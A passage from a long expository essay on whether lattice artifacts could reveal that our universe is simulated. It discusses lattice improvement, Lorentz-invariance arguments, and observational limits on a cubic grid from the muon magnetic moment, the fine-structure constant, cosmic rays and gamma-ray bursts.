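L₀ is the continuous theory the grid is meant to approximate, L₁ contains terms of dimension 5, and L₂ contains terms of dimension 6. The inverse spacing 1/b corresponds to Λ. Only terms that respect the grid's symmetries can appear, as *The static quark potential and scaling behavior of SU(3) lattice Yang-Mills theory* notes. *Renormalization and lattice artifacts* (2010) describes the expansion as a conjecture based on low-order calculations in various theories, but lattice physicists routinely rely on it.

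This expansion has the same form as the one for undiscovered particles. *Chiral properties of dynamical Wilson fermions* describes the artifacts as "new physics" that enters at the energy 1/b. Physicists in a simulation who measured a first-order deviation would therefore have to decide whether a grid or a heavy particle had caused it. If the grid used Wilson's method for fermions, the first-order artifact would not help them much, because it is the same in all directions. Deviations with the symmetry of a cube begin only at order b² and are much smaller.

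Programmers can also cancel the leading artifacts by adding terms to the equations, a technique lattice physicists call improvement. For example, the formula behind fermion doubling compares the points on either side and turns a momentum p into approximately p(1 − (pb)²/6). Using points two steps away makes the error four times as large. Taking 4/3 of the first estimate and subtracting 1/3 of the second cancels these errors and gives approximately p(1 − (pb)⁴/30). At pb = 0.1, the error falls from about 1 part in 600 to 1 part in 300,000.

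The Sheikholeslami-Wohlert term cancels the leading artifact for Wilson's fermions. *Symanzik Improvement with Dynamical Charm* (2018) explains one way to find its coefficient. The continuous theory implies certain exact relations between measurable quantities, and the artifact violates them, so physicists adjust the coefficient until the relations hold. To do this, they must know which continuous theory they want to approximate. They usually stop after the first order because the number of possible terms grows quickly.

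In the collider example, improving the grid removes the effect of 10⁻⁷ and leaves the one of 10⁻¹⁴. An experiment at 10⁴ GeV that can detect a deviation of one part in 10¹⁰ would reveal an unimproved grid with an inverse spacing of up to 10¹⁴ GeV, but an improved one only up to 10⁹ GeV. Detecting an improved grid with an inverse spacing of 10¹¹ GeV would require 10,000 times the precision or 100 times the energy.

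Beane and colleagues acknowledge that improvement "masks much of our ability to probe" the simulation hypothesis, and they think only the very earliest simulations of a universe would lack it.

### Fluids made of hopping particles

Physicists call it universality when different small-scale rules lead to the same large-scale behaviour. Water and oil, for example, have very different molecules, but the same equations describe how both flow, with different values for properties such as density and viscosity. The same equations can even describe the large-scale flow of a lattice gas, in which imaginary particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to simple rules that conserve their number and total momentum.

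Boghosian's *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata* describes the model that Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau introduced in the 1970s. The model's particles move on a square grid, and each point holds at most one particle moving in each of the four directions. If exactly two particles meet head-on, they leave at right angles to their original paths. Otherwise the particles pass through one another. Averaged over many points, the particles flow somewhat like a fluid, but the grid's effect remains visible in the drag on an obstacle, which depends on the obstacle's angle to the grid.

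In 1986 Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau replaced the square grid with a triangular one, on which each point has six neighbours, arranged in a hexagon, instead of four. The two extra neighbours make the flow the same in every direction, to the accuracy of the ordinary equations of fluid flow.

The symmetry of the grid explains this. The viscosity term in those equations involves four directions: that of the force, that of the flow and the two along which the flow varies. One way to see how a grid affects such a term is to choose a direction, take the cosine of its angle to each link at a point, raise each cosine to the fourth power and add the results. On the square grid, the total is 2 along a link and 1 along a diagonal. On the triangular grid, it is 2.25 in every direction. A quantity that involves only four directions can vary in a pattern that repeats every 90 degrees, as the square grid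 does, but not in one that repeats every 60, as the triangular grid does.

With squares in place of fourth powers, the square grid also gives the same total in every direction, so sound waves on it travel at the same speed in all directions, even though the flow does not behave the same way in each. With sixth powers, the triangular grid's total also depends on direction, at about 2.06 along a link and 1.69 halfway between links. Its hexagonal pattern would therefore appear in finer corrections to the flow, which are very small at large scales.

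Another defect of the triangular grid is that a moving fluid carries its swirls along at a speed different from its own, because the grid is at rest. If the density is constant, a physicist can remove the discrepancy by rescaling the velocity. People who knew only this fluid would probably define velocity that way from the start and never notice the discrepancy.

Because of universality, large-scale observations reveal few details of the machinery, but they can reveal something about its symmetry. Someone who measured equal drag in all directions could rule out the square grid without learning what the particles were. The restriction is stronger in three dimensions, where no regular grid has enough symmetry. Frisch and his collaborators solved this problem in 1987 by projecting a four-dimensional grid, with 24 links at each point, down to three dimensions.

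### The argument from Lorentz invariance

We may learn more about small scales from Lorentz invariance than power suppression suggests. In *Lorentz invariance and quantum gravity* (2004), Collins, Perez and colleagues argued that in most theories where a grid or some other structure breaks this symmetry at a very high energy Λ, the effects at ordinary energies E are not reduced by a factor of E/Λ. Many physicists had assumed they would be, but that suppression applies only to terms of dimension 5 or more. Some terms of dimension 4 would give each kind of particle its own maximum speed. Lorentz invariance forbids these terms, but if the small-scale physics violates it, they will generally appear at full strength.

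They appear because of virtual particles. In quantum field theory, a particle moving through empty space keeps turning briefly into other particles and back, and a calculation of its motion has to include virtual particles of every energy up to the highest possible. Those with energies near Λ feel the full effect of the grid. Collins and colleagues calculated the result for a simple theory in which a particle interacts with a fermion with strength g. They used a function f to suppress momenta above Λ in one frame of reference, and found a violation of

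ξ = (g²/6π²) [1 + 2∫₀^∞ x f′(x)² dx],

where x is momentum divided by Λ. The particle's maximum speed changes by a factor of about 1 + ξ/4. The integral cannot be negative, so if g is 1, ξ is at least 0.017 and the speed changes by at least 0.4%. Λ does not appear in the formula, which means that a finer grid would not make the violation smaller.

If there were only one kind of particle, physicists could absorb the change into their definition of the speed of light, much as they can rescale velocity in the lattice gas. But different particles interact with different strengths, so their maximum speeds should differ. Collins and colleagues estimate a difference of between 0.1% and 10%, while experiments limit such differences to well below one part in 10²⁰. In a more recent calculation for electrons and light, Kepuladze (2025, *Lorentz Violation*) finds that a violation in one part of the theory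 spreads to other particles through the same kind of process.

Polchinski's 2011 *Comment on "Small Lorentz violations in quantum gravity"* describes terms of dimension 4 or less as a "direct window" onto the symmetries of high-energy physics, however high the energy. The observed Lorentz symmetry is therefore evidence against many kinds of grid, including ones much too fine for any collider to detect.

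There are exceptions. Supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between fermions and bosons, the other class of particles, could forbid the dangerous terms, though Collins, Perez and Sudarsky doubt that a grainy space-time would have the symmetry this requires. Some forms of discreteness, such as a random scatter of points, may respect Lorentz invariance from the start. Otherwise someone would have to adjust the equations to make the violations cancel to about one part in 10¹⁸.

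Most physicists would reject a fundamental theory that needed such an adjustment. But a simulation's program does not have to be a fundamental theory, and programmers who wanted Lorentz invariance could have tuned it on purpose. Collins and colleagues themselves accept tuning when the grid is only a way of defining a theory mathematically. The programmers would have a lot to tune, since Polchinski counts 19 groups of fields in the standard model, each of which could have its own speed of light. The argument is therefore stronger against an undesigned grid than against a programmed one.

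### Can a grid's own symmetry protect Lorentz invariance?

Beane and colleagues reply that simulators would not need to tune anything, because lattice QCD calculations don't have this problem. These calculations use imaginary time, in which the time coordinate is multiplied by i, the square root of −1. This removes the minus sign that distinguishes time from space in relativity, so time behaves like a fourth direction of space and Lorentz invariance becomes symmetry under rotations in four dimensions. On a grid with equal steps along all four axes, swapping the time axis with a space axis changes nothing. Terms that would give particles different speeds treat time and space differently, so this symmetry rules them out.

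This works for the same reason that sound travels equally fast in all directions on a square grid. The relevant terms of dimension 4 involve only two directions, and a grid with right angles is symmetric enough for those terms. Terms that involve four directions can reveal the grid, but they have dimension 6 and are suppressed by b².

Gambini, Rastgoo and Pullin (2011), in *Small Lorentz violations in quantum gravity*, checked the protection by repeating the calculation of Collins and colleagues on a grid in imaginary time. The violation was exactly zero when the steps in space and time were equal, and small when they were slightly unequal but became equal as the grid was refined. The large violations returned when space was a grid but time was continuous. They sketched an argument that the uncertainty of physical clocks might remove these violations.

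Polchinski objects that we live in real time, where even a grid with equal steps has no symmetry that exchanges time and space. He also argues that, at a finite grid spacing, defining the real-time theory by converting results from imaginary time conflicts with unitarity, the requirement that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. Beane and colleagues say in a footnote that the protection applies in imaginary time. They add that real-time methods exist but currently require too much computation to be practical.

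It is also unclear whether a calculation in imaginary time would produce a world with people in it. A lattice QCD program generates a large sample of possible field configurations and averages over them, rather than computing one moment after another. Perhaps such a sample could contain a history in which physicists do experiments, but a more obvious way to simulate a world would be to advance it step by step, and a program that did this would lack the protective symmetry. Beane and colleagues therefore show in their reply that a grid does not always spoil Lorentz invariance, but not that the kind of grid most likely to have inhabitants would preserve it.

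### What a realist can believe

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, even about things nobody can observe directly. This view is harder to state for effective theories, because physicists expect them to fail at some small distance. Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, argues that realists should believe in what is robust, meaning what people can detect, measure or derive in several independent ways. Jean Perrin argued this way for the existence of molecules in the early twentieth century, after different experiments gave similar figures for the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance.

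Williams uses the renormalization group to apply this test to quantum field theory. Features are robust if they stay the same however physicists model the smallest scales. Those that change with the model, such as fermion doublers, are probably artifacts of the mathematics. In one example, a field is placed on a grid whose spacing is near the Planck length, and the terms that violate Lorentz invariance shrink by a factor of at least 10²⁰ at the size of a proton. But the example uses imaginary time, as Williams notes, so it relies on the same protective symmetry as the reply of Beane and colleagues.

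James Fraser (2018) takes a similar position. Critics often challenge realists to specify which parts of today's theories will survive future discoveries. Fraser suggests that this is easier to do for one theory at a time. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) quotes his view that the renormalization group identifies properties that later theories will contain in some form.

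Laura Ruetsche objects that such results are reassuring only for the range of theories they cover, and that the true small-scale theory might not be a quantum field theory. In *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018), she argues that the method only moves the sceptic's doubts from particular theories to the space of theories under consideration. The possibility of a host world makes this objection more pressing, because a program that computed details only when someone looked, or that edited its inhabitants' memories, would fall well outside the theories that physicists have studied with the renormalization group.

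Ruetsche has since questioned whether this suppression explains why our theories have such a simple form. Physicists turn each coefficient into a plain number by multiplying it by a power of the energy at which they cut the theory off. Much of the apparent shrinking comes from lowering that energy, and the numbers would not shrink in the same way if physicists used a fixed energy instead. This is a fair question about the explanation, but it does not change the collider estimates. If a term of dimension 6 has a coefficient of about 1/Λ², its effect in an experiment at energy E is about (E/Λ)² whichever convention physicists use.

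Williams's test would give the inhabitants of a simulation a good guide to what exists at the scales they can study. By that test, they should believe in any doublers their grid produced, because they could detect these in many ways and could not switch to another grid.

The test gives much less support to the claim that a law that is basic within our universe is fundamental. Many different small-scale structures would produce the same large-scale law, which makes the law robust but also makes it weak evidence about which structure exists. Even if physicists identified that structure, they would have no independent way to detect whether a host world was simulating it.

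Some philosophers doubt that a fundamental law exists, even if our world is not a simulation. According to *Bottoms Up* (2022), Tian Yu Cao and Silvan Schweber argued in 1993 that there is no final theory, only an infinite tower of effective ones. If they are right, our world has no internally basic laws. But if our world is simulated on a grid, the tower ends at the energy 1/b, and any further explanation has to come from the host world.

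## Testing for a cubic space-time grid

Ordinary measurements reveal little about a fine grid, so researchers testing for one must assume a particular kind of grid and work out where its effects would be largest. Beane and colleagues did this in 2012, in the most detailed physical test of the simulation hypothesis so far.

Beane and colleagues suppose that simulators would start as lattice physicists did, with the equations that take the least computation. They therefore assume a classical computer, a cubic grid with the same spacing b in time and all three directions of space, and Wilson's method for fermions without any improvement. They also assume that the simulators found a way to put gravity and the weak nuclear force on a grid, which nobody had managed by 2012. They acknowledge that nobody knows what methods future simulators would use, but think some of today's might still be in use.

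### Why energy depends on direction

In units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant are 1, a massless particle with momentum k has energy E = k in continuous space. On a grid, a program estimates how sharply a wave curves by comparing three neighbouring points, which replaces k² with (4/b²) sin²(bk/2). Each direction of space contributes one such term. The time steps contribute a similar term, in which the sine becomes a hyperbolic sine because the method uses imaginary time. For a massless boson, such as a particle of light, the result is

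sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2),

where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the components of the momentum along the grid's axes.

When x is small, sinh²x is approximately x² + x⁴/3, and sin²x is approximately x² − x⁴/3. Substituting these and multiplying by 4/b² gives

E² + b²E⁴/12 ≈ k² − b²(k₁⁴ + k₂⁴ + k₃⁴)/12.

Since E is very close to k, we can replace E⁴ with k⁴:

E² ≈ k² − b²(k⁴ + k₁⁴ + k₂⁴ + k₃⁴)/12.

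The sum of the fourth powers depends on direction. If the particle moves along an axis, the sum is k⁴. If it moves along the cube's diagonal, each component is k/√3, and the sum is k⁴/3. Taking the square root gives

- E ≈ k(1 − b²k²/12) along an axis
- E ≈ k(1 − b²k²/18) along the diagonal.

Two particles with the same momentum therefore differ in energy by a fraction b²k²/36. At bk = 0.1, this is about 1 part in 3,600. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider have an energy of roughly 10 TeV (10⁴ GeV). For a particle with that energy and a grid with 1/b = 10¹¹ GeV, bk is 10⁻⁷ and the fraction is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

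The approximation fails when k is close to 1/b, but the exact equations show that the grid limits a particle's energy. For a massless fermion on Wilson's grid, the highest energy is about 1.1/b along an axis and 1.9/b along the diagonal.

### The magnetism of the muon

Muons are like electrons but about 207 times heavier. Both particles act as tiny magnets whose strength is described by a number called g. Dirac's equation implies that g/2 is exactly 1, but virtual particles raise it by about 0.00116. Wilson's method for fermions adds a further mb to g/2, where m is the particle's mass and b is the grid spacing, so the effect is much larger for the muon.

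Physicists cannot look for this shift in the electron alone, because they use the electron's magnetism to calculate the strength of electromagnetism, which they need for the prediction. If there were a grid, they would get that strength slightly wrong, and the error would carry over to their prediction for the muon. Beane and colleagues allow for this and find that the measured g/2 of the muon should exceed the predicted value by (m_μ − m_e)b, where m_μ and m_e are the muon and electron masses.

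In 2012 the measured value exceeded the prediction by 2.87 × 10⁻⁹, about 3.6 standard deviations. The difference between the masses is 0.105 GeV, so a grid would explain the whole gap if 1/b were about 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV. Beane and colleagues treated this as an approximate limit because a much coarser grid would have produced a larger gap.

The gap has since almost disappeared. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, give Fermilab's final value of g/2 − 1 as 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. Combining this with an earlier experiment at Brookhaven gives 0.001165920715. The theorists' consensus prediction, presented by Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, is 0.00116592033, which is (38 ± 63) × 10⁻¹¹ below the combined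 measurement.

The same formula now gives only a lower limit on 1/b. The largest gap within one standard deviation is 101 × 10⁻¹¹, so b is at most 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ divided by 0.105 GeV, and 1/b is at least 1.0 × 10⁸ GeV. At two standard deviations, the limit is about 6 × 10⁷ GeV. There is no longer a hint of a grid in the muon data, but the one-standard-deviation limit is only about three times as strict as the 2012 figure, mainly because the prediction is less precise than the measurement.

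Most of the change came from theory. The hardest part of the prediction is the effect of virtual particles that interact through the strong force. Theorists used to estimate it from collisions between electrons and positrons, but the 2025 consensus uses lattice QCD. According to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), this raised the estimate from 6931 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7132 × 10⁻¹¹, an increase equal to about 70% of the 2012 gap. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026) combines lattice results with some collision data and gets a prediction within half a standard deviation of the measurement, which removes this possible sign of a grid in nature. Its lattice calculation uses seven grid spacings between 0.13 and 0.048 femtometres and extrapolates to zero spacing to remove the errors that the grid introduces.

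The collision data are still inconsistent, and Aguillard and colleagues say that physicists must resolve this before they can firmly compare the measurement with theory. If the older data are right, the gap between prediction and measurement would return. But even a perfect prediction would not let the muon measurement detect a very fine grid. With 1/b = 10¹¹ GeV, the shift in g/2 would be about 10⁻¹², about 140 times smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

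### The fine-structure constant

The fine-structure constant, α, measures the strength of electromagnetism and is about 1/137. Physicists can calculate it from the electron's magnetism, or from how fast an atom recoils when it absorbs or emits light, combined with other well-known constants. A grid would affect the electron method but barely affect the recoil method, so the two values of α would differ by about 2πm_e b.

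In 2012 the values differed by (1.9 ± 5.5) × 10⁻¹², which is consistent with zero. Beane and colleagues concluded from this that 1/b is above about 4 × 10⁸ GeV. This limit is stricter than the one from the muon, despite the electron's small mass, because physicists can measure electrons much more precisely.

Both methods have improved since then. *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (Fan, Myers and colleagues, 2022) obtains 1/α = 137.035999166 from the electron, with an uncertainty of 15 in the last two digits. Recoil experiments give 137.035999046 with caesium and 137.035999206 with rubidium, and *Probing a Light Scalar Boson with a few-MeV Proton Beam Deep Underground* (2025) gives their disagreement as 5.5 standard deviations.

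The limit therefore depends on whether one trusts the rubidium or the caesium measurement of α. The rubidium value differs from the electron value by (2.1 ± 1.0) × 10⁻¹², which implies that 1/b is above about 10⁹ GeV. The caesium value differs by (6.4 ± 1.6) × 10⁻¹², which puts the limit at about 4 × 10⁸ GeV.

A grid would make the electron value of 1/α too low. The electron value is lower than the rubidium value, by about two standard deviations, but higher than the caesium value. A grid with 1/b of about 1.5 × 10⁹ GeV could account for the rubidium result, but not for the caesium result or the discrepancy between the two. A difference of two standard deviations is weak evidence, and an undetected error in one of the recoil experiments seems much more likely than a grid. The *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* (2026) includes an independent measurement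 with strontium and ytterbium, which could help to find the cause of the discrepancy.

### Hydrogen and atomic clocks

Some of a grid's effects would depend on direction, unlike the shifts in magnetism. In a hydrogen atom, a cubic grid would shift the energy levels by roughly α⁴m_e³b². If 1/b were 10⁸ GeV, the shift would be about 10⁻²⁶ electronvolts, compared with the 13.6 electronvolts that bind the electron. Beane and colleagues see little chance of detecting such a shift.

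Atomic clocks can test whether an electron's energy depends on its direction of motion. In 2019 physicists in Germany reported comparing two differently oriented clocks, each based on a single ytterbium ion, for six months. Any dependence on direction would have made the difference between the clocks vary as the Earth turned. The physicists found no variation at the level of 10⁻¹⁹, which limits violations of Lorentz invariance for electrons to about 10⁻²¹.

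This result is strong evidence against violations that stay at full strength at low energies, but it hardly restricts a grid whose effects shrink as energy falls. An electron in a hydrogen atom has a momentum of about 4,000 electronvolts. If 1/b is 10¹¹ GeV, b²k² is about 10⁻³³, a trillion times smaller than the clocks' limit. For a similar reason, Beane and colleagues argue that the very strict limits on differences between particles' top speeds do not apply directly to a grid. Those limits assume that each kind of particle has one top speed, but on a grid a particle's speed depends on its momentum.

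### The cosmic-ray cutoff

The strictest limit in the 2012 paper comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that can have millions of times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider. A grid caps a particle's energy at roughly 1/b, so these particles set a lower limit on 1/b.

There is also an ordinary reason to expect few cosmic rays above a certain energy. In 1966 Kenneth Greisen, and independently Georgiy Zatsepin and Vadim Kuzmin, predicted that very energetic protons would lose energy in collisions with the relic radiation from the Big Bang. In a head-on collision, a proton needs an energy of about

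(m_Δ² − m_N²)/4ω

to turn into a heavier particle called a Δ, where m_Δ and m_N are the masses of the Δ and the proton, and ω is the energy of the particle of light. The Δ soon decays into a proton or neutron with less energy and another particle.

The paper gives the cutoff energy as about 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, but the standard value is about 5 × 10¹⁹. The formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁰ electronvolts for light with the average energy of the relic radiation, about 6 × 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. The radiation also includes plenty of light with several times the average energy, so protons start to lose energy well below 2.5 × 10²⁰ electronvolts. The printed figure is probably a misprint for 6 × 10¹⁹, which is 6 × 10¹⁰ GeV and fits the paper's conclusion that 1/b must be at least about 10¹¹ GeV. The spacing b is then at most about 10⁻¹² femtometres, or 10⁻²⁷ metres.

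A more serious doubt is whether the energy cap applies to protons. Beane and colleagues derive it for elementary particles and assume that it also holds for protons, which consist of quarks. But it cannot hold for every composite object. A hard-served tennis ball has about 4 × 10²⁰ electronvolts of energy, more than the cap on a grid with 1/b = 10¹¹ GeV, yet a simulated ball could still fly that fast because its atoms share the energy. The quarks in a proton also share its energy, so the true limit is probably weaker than the paper suggests.

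The limit on 1/b is weaker still if the most energetic cosmic rays are atomic nuclei. *New full-sky studies* (Gálvez Ureña, Anchordoqui and colleagues, 2025) uses a model, fitted to earlier data, in which the sources emit a mixture of helium, nitrogen and silicon. In a nitrogen nucleus with an energy of 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, each of the 14 protons and neutrons has about 4 × 10⁹ GeV, so the limit falls to a few times 10⁹ GeV, even without dividing that energy among quarks.

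### A cubic pattern in the sky

If the grid itself caused the cutoff, the highest-energy cosmic rays would arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube, because the energy cap would be higher along the cube's diagonals than along its axes. If the grid were finer, collisions with the relic radiation would remove most of the energetic protons first and largely hide the pattern. The paper's formula for these collisions includes a correction that depends on direction, but for a proton of 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts and 1/b = 10¹² GeV, the required photon energy varies by only about 0.07% between an axis and a diagonal.

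Astronomers describe patterns in the sky as sums of components called multipoles, numbered by ℓ. A dipole (ℓ = 1) makes one side of the sky brighter than the other, and a quadrupole (ℓ = 2) can make two opposite regions brighter than the band between them. A cube is too symmetric to produce either. Its simplest pattern has ℓ = 4, with six bright spots along the cube's axes and eight faint spots along its diagonals, or the reverse. Rotating a pattern does not change its total strength at each ℓ, so astronomers can look for a cube without knowing its orientation.

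Gálvez Ureña and colleagues measured every multipole up to ℓ = 20, using data from the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina and the Telescope Array in Utah, which together cover the whole sky. The strongest was the quadrupole, at 4.2 standard deviations, but correcting for the number of multipoles and energies tested reduced this to 2.1. They found no significant signal at ℓ = 4.

*Large-scale anisotropies of ultra-high-energy cosmic rays measured at the Pierre Auger Observatory* (2025) reports a clear dipole above 8 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts, at 6.8 standard deviations. Only two other multipoles, ℓ = 17 in the lowest energy range and ℓ = 8 between 16 and 32 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts, exceeded the level that random variation would reach 1% of the time. With so many multipoles and energy ranges tested, one or two such results are unsurprising. A cubic pattern can include ℓ = 8, but it should normally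 be stronger at ℓ = 4 and become clearer at higher energies, and this signal did neither.

The unevenness that astronomers do find looks more like the effect of ordinary sources. The dipole points about 115 degrees away from the centre of our galaxy, which suggests that most of these cosmic rays come from other galaxies. *Update on the intermediate arrival-direction analyses of the Pierre Auger Observatory* (2025) reports an excess from the direction of the constellation Centaurus, at 4.0 standard deviations. A cubic grid would not produce a single bright region like this. In *Probing for anisotropies at different angular scales in the arrival directions* (November 2026), Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues found signs that both this excess and a dipole are present above 32 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts.

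These searches could have missed a weak cubic pattern. The full-sky analysis at the highest energies includes only about 3,400 cosmic rays, so chance alone produces an unevenness of around two per cent. Magnetic fields also bend the paths of charged particles, which could blur the pattern.

### Gamma-ray bursts

Light avoids two of these problems, because magnetic fields don't bend it and photons are not composite. The equation for a massless boson implies that energetic light travels slightly more slowly than ordinary light. Its speed, the rate at which E changes with k, is 1 − b²k²/4 along an axis and 1 − b²k²/6 along a diagonal. If 1/b is 10¹¹ GeV, light of 10 TeV is slower by about 2 parts in 10¹⁵. But over two billion light-years, it would arrive about 160 seconds late along an axis and 105 seconds late along a diagonal, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

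Such delays can be measured with a gamma-ray burst, a brief and very bright explosion in a distant galaxy. In 2022 LHAASO, an observatory in China, recorded light of several TeV from GRB 221009A, a burst roughly two billion light-years away. In 2024 the LHAASO team reported no sign of an energy-dependent delay. For effects that grow with the square of the energy, they found that the characteristic energy must exceed 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the Planck energy, or about 7 × 10¹¹ GeV. By the formulas for the grid, 1/b must then exceed about 3.0 × 10¹¹ GeV if the burst lay along an axis and 2.4 × 10¹¹ GeV if it lay along a diagonal.

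This limit is slightly stricter than the 2012 limit from cosmic rays, and it does not depend on how a grid would affect protons or nuclei. However, it assumes that the simulators used the simplest equation for light.

### Would simulators use such a grid?

Beane and colleagues concede that better methods would hide most of these signs. Some lattice methods keep left-handed and right-handed fermions separate, which would make the first-order shift in magnetism zero or extremely small. The limits from magnetism are also only estimates, since the calculation includes electromagnetism but not the weak force.

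Bostrom raises the same problem and adds that a uniform grid covering the observable universe would be "wildly computationally profligate" for simulators who could instead fill in details only when somebody looks.

The 2012 paper's own figures support him. The paper estimates that the computation needed for lattice QCD grows roughly as L⁵/b⁶, where L is the width of the simulated region and b is the grid spacing. It then projects when computers will be able to simulate regions the size of a cell or a person at a spacing of 0.1 femtometres. But the cosmic-ray limit requires a spacing about 10¹¹ times smaller, which by the same formula would take 10⁶⁶ times as much computation. At that spacing, a grid covering the observable universe would have more than 10¹⁶¹ points.

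Bostrom's objection applies most strongly to simulators who only want to create human lives. Simulators who wanted to study physics, for example by exploring string theory, would have more reason to compute everything. But even they would have little reason to devote computing power to such a fine grid and then use the crudest equations on it.

Beane and colleagues conclude that simulators with finite resources must use a grid spacing greater than zero, which the simulation's inhabitants could in principle discover. But a finite computer does not have to use a grid, and if it does, the spacing could be too small for anyone inside to detect.

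### What a null result excludes

The strictest limits apply only to the simplest equations. The table shows what happens to each limit if the simulators used better ones.

| Observation | 1/b in the 2012 paper | 1/b with later data | With improved equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon magnetism | About 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV | Above 1.0 × 10⁸ GeV | Little or no limit |
| Fine-structure constant | Above 4 × 10⁸ GeV | Above 4 × 10⁸ GeV (caesium) or 10⁹ GeV (rubidium) | Little or no limit |
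| Cosmic-ray energies | Above about 10¹¹ GeV | Above about 10¹¹ GeV if the cap applies to whole protons, or a few times 10⁹ GeV for nitrogen nuclei | Similar, because any regular grid has a highest energy |
| Gamma-ray burst | Not used | Above about 2 × 10¹¹ GeV | Above roughly 10⁷ GeV |

The burst limit falls so far because improved equations would make the delay depend on the fourth power of bk instead of its square. The energy cap is harder to avoid, so the cosmic-ray limit is the most robust.

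The observations therefore exclude a universe that runs on a single uniform cubic grid with the simplest equations and a spacing of more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres. With improved equations, they exclude only spacings above perhaps a hundred times that length. They don't exclude a finer grid, and the Planck length is about eight orders of magnitude smaller than 10⁻²⁷ metres. Nor do they exclude a program that uses finer grids only where they are needed, or one that uses no grid.

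The results apply equally to a universe that isn't simulated. If space itself were a cubic lattice that followed the same equations, the same measurements would rule out the same spacings.

A null result should therefore have little effect on confidence in the simulation hypothesis. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that we are simulated, and a 1% chance that a simulation of our world would use a grid coarse enough for these tests to detect. If an unsimulated world would certainly show no grid, finding none lowers their estimate that we are simulated from 20% to about 19.8%.

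## Whether a grid, a glitch or a shortcut would be evidence of a simulation

Suppose a future observatory found that the most energetic cosmic rays arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube, about as strong as the equations for a grid predict. A simulator's grid would explain the pattern, but so might a space-time that is discrete without anyone having programmed it, or a field with preferred directions that fills an otherwise smooth space.

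Physicists could probably rule out the simplest fields. A field that points the same way everywhere singles out one axis, so it would produce a dipole or quadrupole pattern rather than a cubic one. A more complicated field could single out three perpendicular axes, but it would not have to produce any particular ratio between effects along the axes and along the diagonals, as the simplest equations for a cubic grid do. On such a grid, a massless particle's energy deviates three times as much along an axis as along the cube's diagonal if only space is a grid, and one and a half times as much if time also advances in equal steps. If measurements gave either ratio, a grid would be the better explanation.

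Measurements that revealed a grid in space-time could not show whether it was natural or made by a simulator. An article in The Conversation raises this problem for any evidence that space-time is discrete.

### Natural discreteness

The mathematician Hermann Weyl published the best-known objection to discrete space in 1949. Suppose that space consists of tiny square tiles and that the distance between two places is the number of tiles from one to the other. A square with 500 tiles along each side also has 500 tiles along its diagonal, so the side and the diagonal are equally long. By Pythagoras's theorem, the diagonal should be about 707 tiles long. Smaller tiles don't help, because the side and the diagonal still have the same number of tiles.

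Weyl's argument assumes that distance is a count of adjacent tiles. The philosopher Peter Forrest replied that points could link directly to others much further away. Suppose that any two points within five spacings of each other share a link, and that distance is the smallest number of links between two points. Crossing a square 500 spacings wide along a side then takes 100 links. Crossing it along the diagonal takes 143, because a link that goes three across and four up, followed by one that goes four across and three up, covers seven spacings in each direction. The ratio is 1.43, close to the correct 1.414, and longer links bring it closer. Besides, people measure distances with light and rulers rather than by counting tiles, and waves on a square grid can travel at the same speed in every direction, as sound does in a lattice gas. Weyl's argument therefore rules out one way of defining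 distance in a discrete space, but it does not show that space cannot be discrete.

Some physicists and computer scientists have gone further and proposed that nature works like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed local rule, as in the Game of Life. Konrad Zuse, a German computer pioneer, suggested this in the 1960s, and the American computer scientist Edward Fredkin developed the idea. More recently, the Dutch physicist Gerard 't Hooft has argued that a cellular automaton could underlie quantum mechanics.

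*On testing the simulation theory* (Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes theories of this kind, in which the universe is the computer, from the simulation hypothesis, in which the computer is something else. Fredkin's version is hard to classify. *Simulating Space and Time* (Whitworth, 2010) quotes his remark that the theory requires a place called "Other", which hosts the engine that runs physics. "Other" is in effect a host world, which 't Hooft's automaton doesn't need. People inside the universe could discover the same grid whether or not a host world exists.

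Space-time can also be discrete without forming a grid. In the theory of causal sets, which Luca Bombelli, Joohan Lee, David Meyer and Rafael Sorkin proposed in 1987, space-time consists of separate events, and the basic relation between them is whether one can influence another. The number of events in a region gives its volume. The events are scattered at random, with an average of about one per Planck-sized volume of space-time.

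This randomness preserves Lorentz invariance. A regular grid looks squeezed to an observer who flies past it at high speed. The observer's motion likewise changes the measured shape of a region of space-time but not its volume, and the average number of random events depends only on the volume. A random scatter therefore looks equally random to every steadily moving observer. It would produce no cubic pattern in cosmic rays and need not delay energetic light, so the tests for a grid could miss it.

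Causal sets might also show up in the cosmological constant. A region expected to contain N events contains N give or take about √N. The history of the observable universe would contain about 10²⁴⁴ events, so its random variation is about one part in 10¹²². Before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, Sorkin argued that this variation would produce a cosmological constant of about 10⁻¹²² in Planck units, which is roughly what they found. Beane and colleagues suggested that the same constant might be a programmer's rounding error. Even if it does come from a random scatter of events, a programmer could have chosen the scatter.

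### How much a cubic pattern would change the probabilities

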